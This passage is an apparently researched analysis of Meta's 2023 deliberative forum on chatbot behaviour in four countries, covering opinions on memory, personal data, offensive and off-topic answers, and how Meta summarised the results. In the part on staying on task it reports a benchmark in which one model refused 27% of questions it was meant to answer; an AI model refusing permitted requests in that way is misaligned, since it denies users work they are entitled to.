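Spain also provides the clearest evidence that the forum increased support for memory with access and deletion. Participants and the control group began with nearly the same rating (7.32 and 7.33) and ended almost a point apart (8.15 and 7.17). The American result is less convincing. Participants started half a point below the control group and finished level with it, at 7.50. If the initial gap was due to chance, part of their rise may only be regression to the mean. In Brazil, the effect comes from both a modest rise among participants and a modest fall in the control group.

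### Online activity and standardised responses

Participants rated two proposals to let chatbots use "additional data sources, such as the user's online activity", to personalise their interactions. Only one of them required the user's permission. A further proposal was that chatbots should "prioritize standardized responses" and leave personal data and online activity out of them. The percentages in favour were:

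| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use online activity (permission not mentioned) | 69.6 → 65.0 | 32.6 → 32.1 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 46.6 → 43.4 |
| Use online activity with the user's permission | 83.9 → 83.2 | 58.6 → 58.4 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 67.7 → 70.6 |
| Prioritise standardised responses | 51.0 → 61.2 | 49.4 → 57.0 | 52.7 → 57.2 | 59.0 → 64.6 |

Permission raised support by 18 points in Brazil, 21 in Spain, 26 in Germany and 27 in the United States. The forum had little effect on opinions about online activity. In every country, the difference in differences for both proposals was below 0.3 points and not statistically significant.

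Germans were the most reluctant. Only 58% of them supported chatbots using online activity even with the user's permission, whereas 74% supported chatbots using past conversations if users were simply informed. They therefore seem to have objected to the source of the data as well as to a lack of choice. Brazilians were slightly more favourable to the use of online activity with permission than to the use of past conversations with notice. When the proposal on online activity did not mention permission, the German participants' average was about a point below the control group's both before and after the forum, so the 32% may be too low even for Germans who were interested in taking part. The two German groups' averages were nearly the same when the proposal mentioned permission.

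Using online activity, with no mention of permission, was more popular in every country than using past conversations without informing the user. The difference was 7 points in Germany and 35 in Brazil, although reading someone's activity elsewhere seems more intrusive than remembering what they told the chatbot. This is probably because the proposal on past conversations stated that the user would not know, while the one on online activity did not say, and some participants may have assumed that users would know or had agreed. Brazil's 65% for the online activity proposal therefore does not necessarily show support for secret tracking.

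### A default and an option

Majorities in all four countries wanted chatbots to prioritise standardised responses, and majorities also wanted them to use online activity with permission. At least 44% of participants in Brazil, 37% in Spain, 35% in the United States and 15% in Germany must have supported both. The two preferences conflict when applied to the same answer, because a chatbot can't tailor a recipe to a person while using nothing it knows about them.

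They are compatible if one describes a default and the other an option. A new user would get the ordinary cake recipe, almonds included, and could then allow the chatbot to use their data. Chang and colleagues favour this reading, concluding that participants didn't mind chatbots relying on user data but wanted users to allow it, "not for it to exist by default". The word "prioritize" is consistent with this reading because it allows exceptions.

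But none of the proposals mentioned a default, and some participants may have agreed with whatever they were shown. At least 26% of Brazilians and 16% of Spaniards supported both standardised responses and a proposal to use online activity that didn't mention permission. A preference for standardised responses by default, with personalisation as an option, would explain those answers only if these participants assumed that permission would be required. The organisers could have settled this by asking whether personalisation should be on or off until the user changes it.

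Chang and colleagues also write that standardised responses had more approval overall than using online activity when permission wasn't mentioned, but less than using it with permission. Standardised responses had a higher average rating than use without a mention of permission in all four countries, but a larger share in favour only in Germany and the United States. Use with permission had a larger share in favour than standardised responses in every country. By average rating, though, Germans slightly preferred standardised responses (6.17 to 6.01) and Americans rated the two equally (6.78), so a company in either country would have about as much support for not using personal data as for asking permission to use it.

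The forum may have increased support for standardised responses in Brazil, where the average rating rose by 0.72 among participants and by 0.21 in the control group, a significant difference. In the other countries, the changes among participants did not differ significantly from those in the control group.

### How Meta described the result

In Meta's April 2024 summary, Broxmeyer reported that a majority believed chatbots should be able to use past conversations as long as people are informed, and that agreement "rose as a result of the deliberations". There was a majority in all four countries, but support rose only in Spain, by 11.3 points, and in the United States, by 7.3. It fell by 0.4 points in Brazil and 2.6 in Germany. In the United States, the average rating rose no more among participants than in the control group, so only the Spanish results are good evidence that the forum increased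 agreement.

Meta may have pooled the four samples. Weighting each country by its number of participants gives a rise from about 74% to 78%, even though support fell in two countries. Meta may instead have confused two proposals, since support for memory with access and deletion did rise in all four countries. The summary omits that proposal, although it was the most popular version after the discussions and would require companies to do more than give notice.

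Meta's March 2026 account of how it used the forum also mentions user controls in general but not deletion. Meta writes that the findings informed its strategy on chatbot memory, including what information chatbots can remember and when they can be personalised. As an example, it cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are made aware. This is only a mild exaggeration, since support was between 74% and 84% and opposition was no higher than 14%. The page is the company's own account of its decisions, and it doesn't describe what Meta would have done about memory if participants had answered differently.

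## Predictable, offensive and off-topic answers

Nine of the forum's proposals were about how predictable a chatbot's answers should be and whether they may offend people or stray from the chatbot's intended job. The organisers placed these ideas close together, but an answer can be unpredictable without being offensive or off-topic.

Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) describes Zach, one of the characters the company had launched a month earlier, as a "big brother who will roast you" played by the YouTuber MrBeast. Suppose someone asks Zach whether a headache after a fall is serious. If the chatbot gives the standard medical advice, its answer is predictable and inoffensive but has nothing to do with roasting. If it mocks the user's clumsiness before giving the same advice, the medical content is just as predictable, but the user may take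 offence. It could also decline to discuss health and tell a random, harmless riddle, which would be unpredictable and inoffensive and would keep to entertainment.

Developers can adjust predictability by itself. Many language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied but not necessarily ruder.

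Two of the proposals contrasted "unpredictable and edgy" answers with predictable ones, so participants had to rate surprise and edginess together. Those who wanted surprising but clean jokes had no good way to say so. Chang and colleagues also link the two in their introduction, where they present predictability as a way to avoid offence. This is partly right, since a company can check predictable answers more easily before it releases a chatbot. Two weeks before the forum, Clegg said that Meta had spent thousands of hours stress-testing its characters but couldn't guarantee that they would never produce something inappropriate, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Clegg Working to Prevent 'Inappropriate' Replies from New AI Chatbots* (2023). But a chatbot can also be predictably offensive, as a good roasting bot would be.

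### Information and amusement

These are the percentages in favour of the three proposals on predictability and the proposal on defaults, before and after the discussions:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for information should put consistent and predictable answers before unpredictable and edgy ones | 70.9 → 75.8 | 63.2 → 75.0 | 69.9 → 74.8 | 71.2 → 75.8 |
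| Chatbots for amusement should put unpredictable and edgy answers before predictable and inoffensive ones | 52.0 → 49.3 | 42.3 → 47.7 | 48.8 → 55.8 | 44.1 → 49.3 |
| Users should be able to control how predictable a chatbot is | 67.6 → 69.4 | 59.1 → 70.4 | 66.2 → 71.9 | 66.5 → 75.2 |
| Chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66.0 → 73.3 | 60.9 → 65.5 | 68.4 → 66.0 | 62.8 → 67.1 |

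After the discussions, about 75% of participants in each country wanted predictable answers from chatbots that provide information. This was one of the forum's closest agreements between countries.

Opinions on chatbots made for amusement were much more divided. Spain was the only country where a majority wanted them to prioritize unpredictable and edgy answers. Chang and colleagues write that participants' support for predictable information chatbots "did not translate" into support for unpredictable entertaining ones, but there was no reason to expect it to. Supporters also outnumbered opponents by almost two to one or more in every country, and opposition ranged from 21% to 26%.

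The forum probably had some effect on these opinions in Germany and Spain. In Germany, the average rating for predictable information chatbots rose by 0.41 among participants and fell by 0.30 in the control group. In Spain, the average rating for edgy amusement chatbots rose by 0.56 among participants and 0.07 in the control group. Both differences are significant, but the German one depends partly on the control group's unexplained fall.

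Large majorities wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default, and large majorities also wanted users to control predictability. At least 36% of German participants and 43% of Brazilian participants must have supported both, with Spain and the United States in between. The two positions are compatible, since a chatbot could have these defaults and let users change them. However, the proposal on user control covered only predictability, so participants who supported an option for more varied answers could still have opposed one for offensive answers.

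### Permission to offend

Three proposals dealt with offence directly. Each would let some chatbots "give responses in ways, or on topics, that some people might find offensive". The percentages in favour, before and after, were:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots with an entertaining character, or that tell jokes | 52.4 → 45.7 | 37.5 → 44.8 | 42.5 → 49.2 | 45.1 → 52.7 |
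| Chatbots that are assistants | 45.0 → 37.3 | 33.0 → 33.3 | 38.4 → 40.7 | 42.3 → 38.3 |
| All chatbots, if users are informed | 56.0 → 49.7 | 41.1 → 41.9 | 47.9 → 50.8 | 44.5 → 50.7 |

By the end, only three of the twelve results were majorities: entertainers in the United States, and all chatbots with informed users in Spain and the United States. All three majorities were too small, given the sample sizes, to be clearly above half.

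Chang and colleagues write that the proposal with informed users had the most support of the three. That was true in Brazil and Spain, but in Germany and the United States more participants supported the proposal on offensive entertainers. The proposal on assistants had the least support in all four countries. It was also the only one that more participants opposed than supported in every country, though the two sides were nearly equal in Brazil.

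Brazil was at first the most tolerant of offensive answers, but it lost its majorities for allowing them from entertainer chatbots and from all chatbots with informed users. The forum probably caused the second change, because the average rating fell by 0.51 among participants and rose by 0.14 in the control group. No other change on offence differed significantly between participants and the control group, so the American majorities are weak evidence that discussion makes people more tolerant.

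In Germany, supporters of offensive entertainers outnumbered opponents by 45% to 37%, but the average rating was 4.86, just below the middle of the scale, so the opponents must have felt more strongly. A company that compared only the two percentages would miss this, and when chatbots give offensive answers, a few very upset people may matter more than many mildly amused ones. In some countries, there were also wide gaps between men and women and between age groups that the national figures don't show.

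Mentioning offence explicitly seems to have put people off. Opposition to entertainers giving offensive answers was 6 to 14 points higher than opposition to amusement chatbots giving "unpredictable and edgy" ones. Some participants evidently liked the idea of an edgy chatbot only when the possible offence wasn't mentioned, or had been thinking mostly of the unpredictability.

The wording on offence is ambiguous because it covers both how a chatbot answers and what it discusses. An assistant that calls a user an idiot is offensive in manner, while one that politely explains how abortion is performed, or what a racial slur means, may offend some people just by discussing the topic. Almost any answer about religion or sex would also be one that "some people might find offensive". Participants who opposed offensive assistants may only have wanted them to be polite, so the result can't justify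 making an assistant refuse questions on sensitive subjects.

### Why informing users helped less

In every country, majorities supported chatbots that remember past conversations (74% to 84%) and human-like chatbots (52% to 63%), as long as users are informed. Under the same condition, only 42% to 51% supported offensive answers.

Informing users may still have made a difference. The organisers never asked whether all chatbots should be able to offend people without informing them, so the effect of this condition can't be measured directly. The closest comparison is with the proposal on assistants, which lacked the condition and had 9 to 12 points less support. Since "all chatbots" includes assistants, at least that share of participants approved of the broader permission but not the narrower one. Some of them may have thought that informing users made it acceptable, while others may have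 disliked the idea of a rude assistant only when a proposal specifically mentioned it.

Offence is probably a different kind of problem from secrecy. If people object to a chatbot secretly remembering their conversations, telling them about it removes the secrecy, but warning them that a joke may be offensive doesn't change the joke. The joke may also hurt someone other than the person who was warned. Meta had just made its assistant available in group chats, where one friend could ask for a joke at another's expense, and a joke about an ethnic group can harm people who never use the chatbot.

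### Staying on task

The last two proposals would stop a chatbot from answering questions outside its purpose. One concerned chatbots with "a specific entertaining personality" and the other concerned chatbots whose primary purpose is a task. Support for these limits was:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit entertaining chatbots | 41.6 → 47.9 | 40.8 → 48.5 | 41.3 → 56.2 | 42.7 → 58.3 |
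| Limit task-based chatbots | 49.9 → 51.9 | 52.5 → 59.0 | 52.1 → 62.4 | 60.8 → 67.5 |

After the discussions, majorities in all four countries wanted to limit task-based chatbots, though Brazil's was narrow. Only Spain and the United States had majorities for limiting entertaining chatbots, but in Brazil and Germany more participants supported this limit than opposed it.

Chang and colleagues see "a clear distinction" in people's minds between the two types of chatbot. The gap in support was 9 to 11 points in Germany and the United States but only 4 in Brazil and 6 in Spain, where the average ratings differed by less than 0.2. The type of chatbot made more difference when participants were asked about letting it offend people, which had 8 to 14 points more support for entertainers than for assistants.

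They also write that the discussions made participants more willing to limit entertaining chatbots. There is good evidence of this in Spain, where the average ratings for both limits rose significantly more among participants than in the control group. In the United States, support for limiting entertaining chatbots rose by almost 16 points, but nearly a quarter of participants were undecided at first, and the control group's average rating rose about half as much as theirs. In Germany, support and opposition both grew by about seven points as people made up their minds, and the average hardly changed.

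It is unclear what the limit on entertaining chatbots would forbid. A question about headaches is off-topic for a chatbot that books flights, but a character like Zach is defined mainly by his manner and can discuss headaches, taxes or football in the same mocking voice. Some participants may have wanted such a chatbot to refuse medical questions, while others may only have wanted it to stay in character. Read literally, either limit would also stop a chatbot from telling a user with a head injury to see a doctor. Most supporters probably did not want that result, but the proposals had no exception for emergencies.

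### Rules for single-purpose bots

The proposals suited the products Meta was launching in 2023, which included Zach, Max, a "seasoned sous chef" for cooking tips, and Bru, a "wisecracking sports debater". Tech Brew (2023) reported that many of Meta's rivals were trying to build a single assistant for everything, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expected people to want different AIs for different things. Even then the categories overlapped, since Max had both a task and a personality. Meta also had a general assistant, Meta AI.

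A general assistant has no single purpose and may explain a tax form and write a rude limerick for the same person. A rule about "chatbots intended primarily for information" would therefore have to apply to each request, with predictable answers about tax and more freedom in limericks. That is a natural extension of what participants supported, but they rated types of chatbot, not types of request. Someone who accepts offensive jokes from a comedy bot might not want them from an assistant that also helps their children with homework.

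Limits on off-topic answers mean little for a general assistant, but they matter when a business uses a general model for one job. Anthropic, for example, lets businesses build products on its model Claude. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that these businesses may prevent it from producing content unrelated to their "core use case". An airline could even tell it not to discuss the weather, so that customers don't mistake its remarks for a forecast of delays. Users can adjust the model's behaviour only as far as the business allows, although there are some protections for users that the business cannot change. The business therefore largely chooses the limits. The forum's participants rated whether limits should exist, but not who should set them.

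Such limits are also difficult to enforce. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave general models written instructions for 21 narrow roles, with examples of what to refuse, and then asked them factual questions on other subjects. On average, three of the more capable models failed to refuse 12% of the plainly off-topic questions in English. When the researchers reworded the questions to look relevant to the role, the failure rate in their table rose to 83%. (Their text says 71%, which is the increase in percentage points.) Stricter models refuse too much. One refused almost every plainly off-topic question, but also 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer. Newer models may do better, but "should not be able to respond" is a hard standard to meet when the model knows the answer.

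The idea of an inoffensive default under the user's control has carried over more easily. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of fixed safety rules and a larger set of defaults, including tone, that users and developers can change. By default its models should not be abusive, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. This goes further than the forum's proposal on user control because users can change how offensive the answers are as well as how predictable.

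### Meta's neutral default

Meta wrote in March 2026 that the forum had helped a team of design and product experts choose "a more neutral user experience as a default setting" for AI agents "to start with". The closest match among the proposals is that chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default. If Meta meant that, between 66% and 73% of participants in each country agreed with its choice. The phrase "to start with" suggests that users can change the setting, which most participants also wanted.

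But "neutral" could equally refer to answers that use no personal data, or to a less human-like manner, and Meta cites no proposal or percentage. Broxmeyer's 2024 summary of the key findings doesn't mention predictability, offence or off-topic answers. Nothing links the forum to Meta's decision to retire its celebrity characters less than a year after their launch, which Social Media Today attributed to a lack of public interest in talking to them.

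## What the discussions changed

A weekend like this one can change people in several ways, and Meta's summary of the forum mixes up at least two of them. A participant might learn that chatbots sometimes make things up without changing her opinions. She might form an opinion, answering "don't know" to a proposal in the first survey and rating it 5 in the second, or change one, moving from a 3 to a 5. But if everybody else also moved up by two points, the same people would still be keener than she is.

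### What people learned

Both surveys had five questions that tested what people knew about chatbots, and the information pack contained all the answers. These are the percentages who answered correctly before and after the forum, from Chang and colleagues:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | 39.8 → 45.2 | 40.2 → 45.1 | 59.8 → 63.0 | 69.1 → 76.0 |
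| Challenges of using them | 23.1 → 26.3 | 30.8 → 43.4 | 33.4 → 46.6 | 51.2 → 63.4 |
| How chatbots work | 38.2 → 36.5 | 43.9 → 49.4 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 29.5 → 37.3 |
| What "hallucinations" are | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
| What data large language models train on | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |

A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot makes up and presents as fact. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT.

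The share of correct answers rose in 19 of 20 cases (five questions in each of four countries), and the biggest gain in every country was on the question about hallucinations. The average gain across the five questions was 11 percentage points in Germany, 9 in Spain and the United States, and 4 in Brazil. Chang and colleagues don't explain why the gain in Brazil was so much smaller.

Even after the forum, a majority answered correctly in only four of the 20 cases. This is surprising, since about 60% of participants had used a chatbot before the first survey. The marking may have been strict. On the question about challenges, people had to select every answer that applied and presumably got no credit if they missed one.

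On the questions with a single right answer, correct answers rose as "don't know" answers fell. Chang and colleagues infer that participants were mostly filling gaps in their knowledge rather than correcting false beliefs.

The published results include no knowledge scores for the control group, so some people may have done better only because they had seen the questions before. But that could hardly explain a 20-point rise on a technical term.

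The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked about hallucinations again in November 2025, at a Meta forum on AI wearables such as smart glasses with 319 American participants. Correct answers rose from 38.4% to 55.0%, about the same gain as in 2023. The lab concluded that the 2025 event had clarified definitions but not necessarily improved people's understanding of how AI works. The American results from 2023 followed a similar pattern, as correct answers rose 16 points on hallucinations but only 8 on how chatbots work and 5 on training data.

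### Meta's figure of 20.5%

In Meta's summary, Broxmeyer wrote that the deliberation had changed participants' perspectives "by as much as 20.5% on some questions". But the largest change on any proposal was a 16.1-point rise in American opposition to chatbots using past conversations without informing the user.

Meta's figure of 20.5 almost certainly comes from the share of Germans who knew what hallucinations are, which rose from 39.5% to 60.0%. No other change in Chang and colleagues' tables is 20.5 points. This is a good result for the briefing materials, but it measures knowledge of a term rather than a change in perspective. A reader of the summary would naturally think that a fifth of the participants had changed their minds about how chatbots should behave.

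### From "don't know" to an opinion

Support for a proposal can rise without a single opponent changing sides. This is how Germans answered the proposal that chatbots for information should put predictable answers first, in percent:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 63.2 | 75.0 | +11.8 |
| In the middle | 12.3 | 12.5 | +0.2 |
| Disagree | 10.4 | 9.7 | −0.7 |
| Don't know | 14.1 | 2.7 | −11.4 |

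Agreement rose by almost exactly as much as "don't know" fell. The simplest explanation is that undecided people made up their minds and nearly all of them agreed. These are net figures, though, so other changes of opinion may have cancelled each other out. Among Germans who gave a rating, agreement rose only from 74% to 77%.

In Brazil, opposition to chatbots using past conversations without telling users rose by 14.3 points. Support fell by 11.4 points and "don't know" answers by only 0.7, so most of the new opponents must have previously held a different opinion.

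There is good evidence that the forum helped people form opinions. Goyal and colleagues calculated that the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants but only from 8.3% to 8.2% in the control group, so answering the same questions twice was evidently not enough to produce the drop. This is one of the forum's clearest effects, and it is relevant to Fishkin's original complaint that polls record answers from people who have barely thought about the question.

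Discussion occasionally increased the share of "don't know" answers. In Brazil, it rose from 4.8% to 7.1% on whether all chatbots may give offensive answers if users are informed, and from 6.3% to 8.4% on standardised responses. Some people may have become less sure after hearing the other side.

### How many opinions changed

The 30 statistically significant differences in differences, out of 144, are unevenly spread, with 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven in total. One Spanish and one American result belong to the question on how often chatbots should say that they are bots, where the averages aren't ratings. Leaving out that question, 28 of 140 remain. The table compares them with the number of significant changes within each group:

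| Significant changes, out of 35 per country | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among participants | 12 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 52 |
| In the control group | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Difference in differences | 7 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| Both among participants and in the difference in differences | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 24 |

(Chang and colleagues mark a few changes as significant in one table but not in another. These counts include them.)

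The forum clearly changed some opinions. Ten of the 28 effects are significant at the stricter 1% level, and chance would produce only one or two of those. Up to five or six of the other 18 could be due to chance, and the tables don't show which.

Most of the effects were also modest, with only four larger than three quarters of a point on the 11-point scale. Brazilians turned against chatbots using past conversations without telling users. Germans became more favourable to national organisations as sources of information, and Spaniards to two proposals for using past conversations if users are told, one of which would also let users access and delete them.

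American participants' ratings changed significantly on 15 proposals, more than in any other country, but only three of these changes differed significantly from the control group's. Seven other American effects were around 0.4 points but not significant, so the forum may have had small effects that the surveys couldn't detect. Hewitt and colleagues use the American participants' shifts as a benchmark for judging how chatbots influence people, but for most of the proposals it is uncertain whether the deliberation caused the shift.

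The discussions had no significant effect on support for 14 of the 35 proposals in any country, and no proposal had a significant change in support in all four. Support for the same two proposals changed significantly in Brazil, Spain and the United States. It fell for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling users, and rose for letting them do so if users are told and can access and delete the conversations.

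The forum seems to have made Brazilians less willing to let people get secret help from a chatbot with their relationships, and to have moved them away from international viewpoints. Germans moved the other way on the first proposal and Spaniards on the second, but these changes are not convincing, because the German effect comes mostly from the control group and the Spanish participants' own rise was not significant.

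Fishkin and Luskin found in earlier polls that the people who ended up knowing the most accounted for much of the change in opinion. Chang and colleagues don't test this for the 2023 forum. The national results don't suggest a close link between learning and opinion change. Americans learned as much as Spaniards but had far fewer significant effects, and Brazilians learned the least but had the largest of these effects. Four countries are too few to establish whether there is a link, and individuals may still have followed the earlier pattern.

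### Opinions that stayed the same

Chang and colleagues stress that unchanged opinions are also results. If participants kept their view after hearing the arguments against it, the view has been tested in a way that it wouldn't be in an ordinary poll. In Brazil, for example, more than 83% supported using online activity with the user's permission both before and after the forum. This was one of the most popular ideas in the country, but a company that looked only for large changes would overlook it.

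The discussions may not have tested participants' opinions severely. The average participant spent two hours in the small groups, which is roughly three minutes per proposal if divided evenly among the 38. Chang and colleagues write that participants became more confident in their original opinions, but they publish no measure of confidence.

### Changing places

An unchanged average doesn't mean that nobody changed their mind. Suppose four people rate a proposal twice:

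| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 |
| Carla | 6 | 5 |
| David | 9 | 9 |

The average is 5.5 both times and the ratings are equally spread out, yet three of the four people gave a different answer. To detect this kind of movement, Goyal and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, known as τ (tau). It compares every possible pair of people and checks whether the one who was keener before is still keener afterwards:

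τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Of the six pairs, two have reversed because Ana has overtaken Ben and Carla, and the other four are in the same order. So τ is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33. It would be 1 if all four people had moved up by one point, because every pair would have kept its order, and −1 if every pair had reversed.

Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling "opinion mixing". On 41 of the forum's 44 opinion questions (93%), τ was lower among participants than in the control group, which means that participants changed places more. The median τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, so about 34 in every 100 pairs reversed their order among participants, compared with about 31 in the control group. The forum's effect was therefore consistent but small. Most of the reshuffling happens even when people just answer the same survey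 twice, because their answers vary. In Meta's much larger 2022 forum on the metaverse, τ was also lower among participants on 69 of 71 questions.

Goyal and colleagues take the extra reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their positions instead of drifting together. It does rule out everyone simply moving the same way, but it can't show that they moved for good reasons. If every participant just adopted the average opinion of their own small group, people in different groups would often swap places because the groups' averages would differ, and τ would fall across the forum without anyone weighing an argument. More careless answers at the end of a long weekend would also lower it. Goyal and colleagues also appear to have calculated τ for all four countries together, so a shift in one country could reorder people even if nobody within that country changed places.

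The researchers studied the role of reasons using a different event, a 2021 deliberation with 617 participants from American colleges. They had language models rate 6,232 statements from the discussions. Groups moved further towards a proposal when more of what members said supported it, and this link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes to support their points. Whether an argument was new made no detectable difference. The event had no control group, and the researchers warn that these links may not be causal. They could not repeat the analysis for the 2023 forum because its transcripts didn't match the survey questions neatly.

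Opinions moved "often toward consensus", as Meta stated, but the discussions account for only part of that movement. In Goyal and colleagues' data, variance, a measure of how spread out the ratings are, fell on 40 of the 44 questions among participants, but it also fell on 43 in the control group. The median fall was larger among participants (9.3%, compared with 5.8%), but when the researchers compared the groups question by question, the median gap was only 1.7 percentage points. Large falls were more common among participants, whose variance fell by over 10% on 20 questions, compared with six in the control group.

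### What people said, and who spoke

Chang and colleagues left most of the reasons behind the changes for later reports. Their introduction mentions a qualitative section on why some participants changed their minds, but the document does not include one. The Behavioral Insights Team gives a short account, based on a sample of the discussions, of nuanced conversations in which people used real-life examples and explored ethical arguments. Americans treated legality as an important feature of a chatbot's design, while Germans and Spaniards thought a universal ethical code was critical.

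Americans emphasised legality, yet they were the least supportive of letting people use chatbots in any way they like "within legal bounds". They may have seen the law as a minimum requirement rather than as permission for everything else. But the team doesn't report how many people made these points, or whether anyone changed an opinion after hearing them. It also helped to run the forum and offers to run similar ones for clients, so it has an interest in presenting the conversations favourably.

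Critics of deliberation say that it favours people with social advantages, so it matters who did the talking. Alexandra Cirone, a political scientist who sits on a governance council at Meta, studied whether the number of women in a group made a difference. The organisers had assigned people to groups at random, which makes such comparisons fairly reliable. According to LSE's *Gender dynamics in online deliberation* (2025), Cirone found a persistent gender gap in engagement, but the make-up of the group had surprisingly little effect on how satisfied people were. A speaking queue and a 45-second limit evidently didn't remove the gap, though the summary doesn't give its size.

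The gap between men's and women's opinions did not consistently narrow, as it might have if men had dominated the discussions and drawn women towards their views. In Spain, the gap on romance with chatbots narrowed from 19 points to 12 because women moved towards the men's position, but in Brazil the gap on human-like chatbots widened from 7 points to 14.

Ciesla's conference paper *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling* describes the forum's questions and design, but its abstract has no findings on who spoke. In a related conference paper, *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone set out to measure speaking, interrupting and voting, and to compare people who were easy to recruit with those who took more effort. Their abstract doesn't include results.

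Participants in every country liked the event, rating the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10, and Brazilians were the most positive. One Brazilian quoted by the Behavioral Insights Team had "never stopped much before to think about the topic". Participants urged technology companies to hold more such events and to be more transparent. The ratings come only from people who stayed to the end and filled in the second survey, so they exclude anyone who left out of boredom or frustration. People can also enjoy a badly balanced discussion. At the 2025 wearables forum, 87% of participants found the event valuable, but 20% agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

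The goodwill did not necessarily extend to Meta, the forum's sponsor. *Rebuilding Trust?*, by Kim, Dale and Tsoir, uses the control group to test whether the forum changed people's trust in one another and in institutions, but the abstract doesn't give the result.

### A better opinion of AI

By the second survey, participants in all four countries thought better of AI and more of them had tried a chatbot. But they also became more aware of some of its faults. These are the percentages before and after:

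| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 77.6 → 81.7 | 56.4 → 61.0 | 65.8 → 74.6 | 49.8 → 54.4 |
| Have used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot | 62.0 → 74.3 | 61.7 → 69.0 | 64.2 → 73.6 | 59.5 → 71.3 |
| Chatbots help people become more creative | 66.7 → 71.6 | 52.9 → 62.0 | 53.8 → 60.6 | 55.0 → 59.7 |
| Chatbots replicate biases in their training data | 47.7 → 50.6 | 56.2 → 60.1 | 52.6 → 63.9 | 57.3 → 69.0 |

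The first row combines three questions about AI's impact on people's everyday life, work environment and personal life. In the United States, a positive view of AI became the majority view only after the discussions, although Chang and colleagues and Meta both write that a majority in each country already held this view and that it then grew.

Chang and colleagues attribute the rise in chatbot use to the deliberations and say that more people saw AI positively "after deliberating", but they publish no control-group figures for any of these questions. Chatbots were spreading quickly in late 2023, and the share of people who have ever used one can only go up. The 12-point rise among Brazilians seems too large for the general trend to explain, and the invitation itself may have made people curious enough to try a chatbot. The forum's effect on views of AI is much less certain, since positive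 views rose by less than 5 points in three of the countries.

Participants became more favourable to AI in general but less willing to let chatbots use their past conversations without telling them. MediaPost's *Stanford Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* concluded that the more people talk about chatbots, the more they accept them, which is too simple given the results on the proposals. It also suggested that companies could benefit from teaching consumers about the technology through advertising campaigns. But participants had read arguments on both sides and questioned experts, which people don't do when they watch an advertisement.

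Positive views also rose in all five countries at the 2024 forum and again in the United States in 2025. In its June 2026 report, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares the American results after discussion, 54.4% in 2023 and 47.2% in 2025, and calls this a drop of 9.7 percentage points, but the difference is 7.2 points. The report attributes the 2025 figure to the wearables forum in one place and to an industry-wide forum in another.

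If the figure comes from the 319 participants in the wearables forum, the 7.2-point drop is just short of statistical significance by a rough calculation that ignores weighting. The share with positive views before the discussions is a better guide to public opinion, and it fell further, from 49.8% to 38.2%, which is too much to attribute to chance. The two samples may still have differed in other ways, and the later event was not about chatbots. Discussion raised positive views by 9 points in 2025, twice as much as in 2023, but the 2025 participants still ended less positive about AI than the 2023 participants had started.

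## How far the four countries agreed

Majorities in all four countries supported letting chatbots use people's online activity with permission, but the majority was 58% in Germany and 83% in Brazil. Support for allowing romance with chatbots ended at about 37% in every country, after rising by more than 11 points in Germany and hardly changing in Brazil. How far the countries agreed therefore depends heavily on whether agreement means having majorities on the same side, similar levels of support, or opinions that move in the same direction.

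For a company that wants a single rule for every country, what matters most is whether majorities in each country took the same side. Levels of support show how many people in each country would dislike that rule. The direction in which opinion changed is evidence about the discussions but is little help in choosing a rule.

### Majorities on the same side

This count excludes the disclosure question, because participants chose one of four answers. That leaves 36 items in Chang and colleagues' tables. On two of these, participants placed themselves between two positions. "Support" means the share who wanted human-like chatbots for one, and the share who wanted people to know when a chatbot is helping someone in a relationship with them for the other.

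After the discussions, 21 of the 36 items had majority support in all four countries, 7 had it in none, and 8 had it in only some. By this measure the countries agreed on 28 items, up from 24 before the forum, when 16 items had majority support in all four countries, 8 in none and 12 in only some. Some of the increase comes from people who stopped answering "don't know", since those answers count against a majority.

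Five of the 21 shared majorities had less than 55% support in at least one country. For example, only 51% of Germans wanted chatbots to rely primarily on national organisations for information, and 51.7% of Americans wanted chatbots to be as human-like as possible if users are informed. With about 400 people in each sample, actual support in such cases could easily be below half.

Only two of the seven unpopular items had majority opposition in all four countries: making chatbots human-like without informing users, and letting people use a chatbot's help in a relationship without the other person knowing. (The tables don't give the level of opposition for two of the other five.)

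This table lists the eight items that divided the countries, followed by six that didn't. The figures are percentages in favour after the discussions, and the gap is the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest country.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority in some countries** | | | | | | |
| Use online activity (permission not mentioned) | 65.0 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 37.0 | 32.9 |
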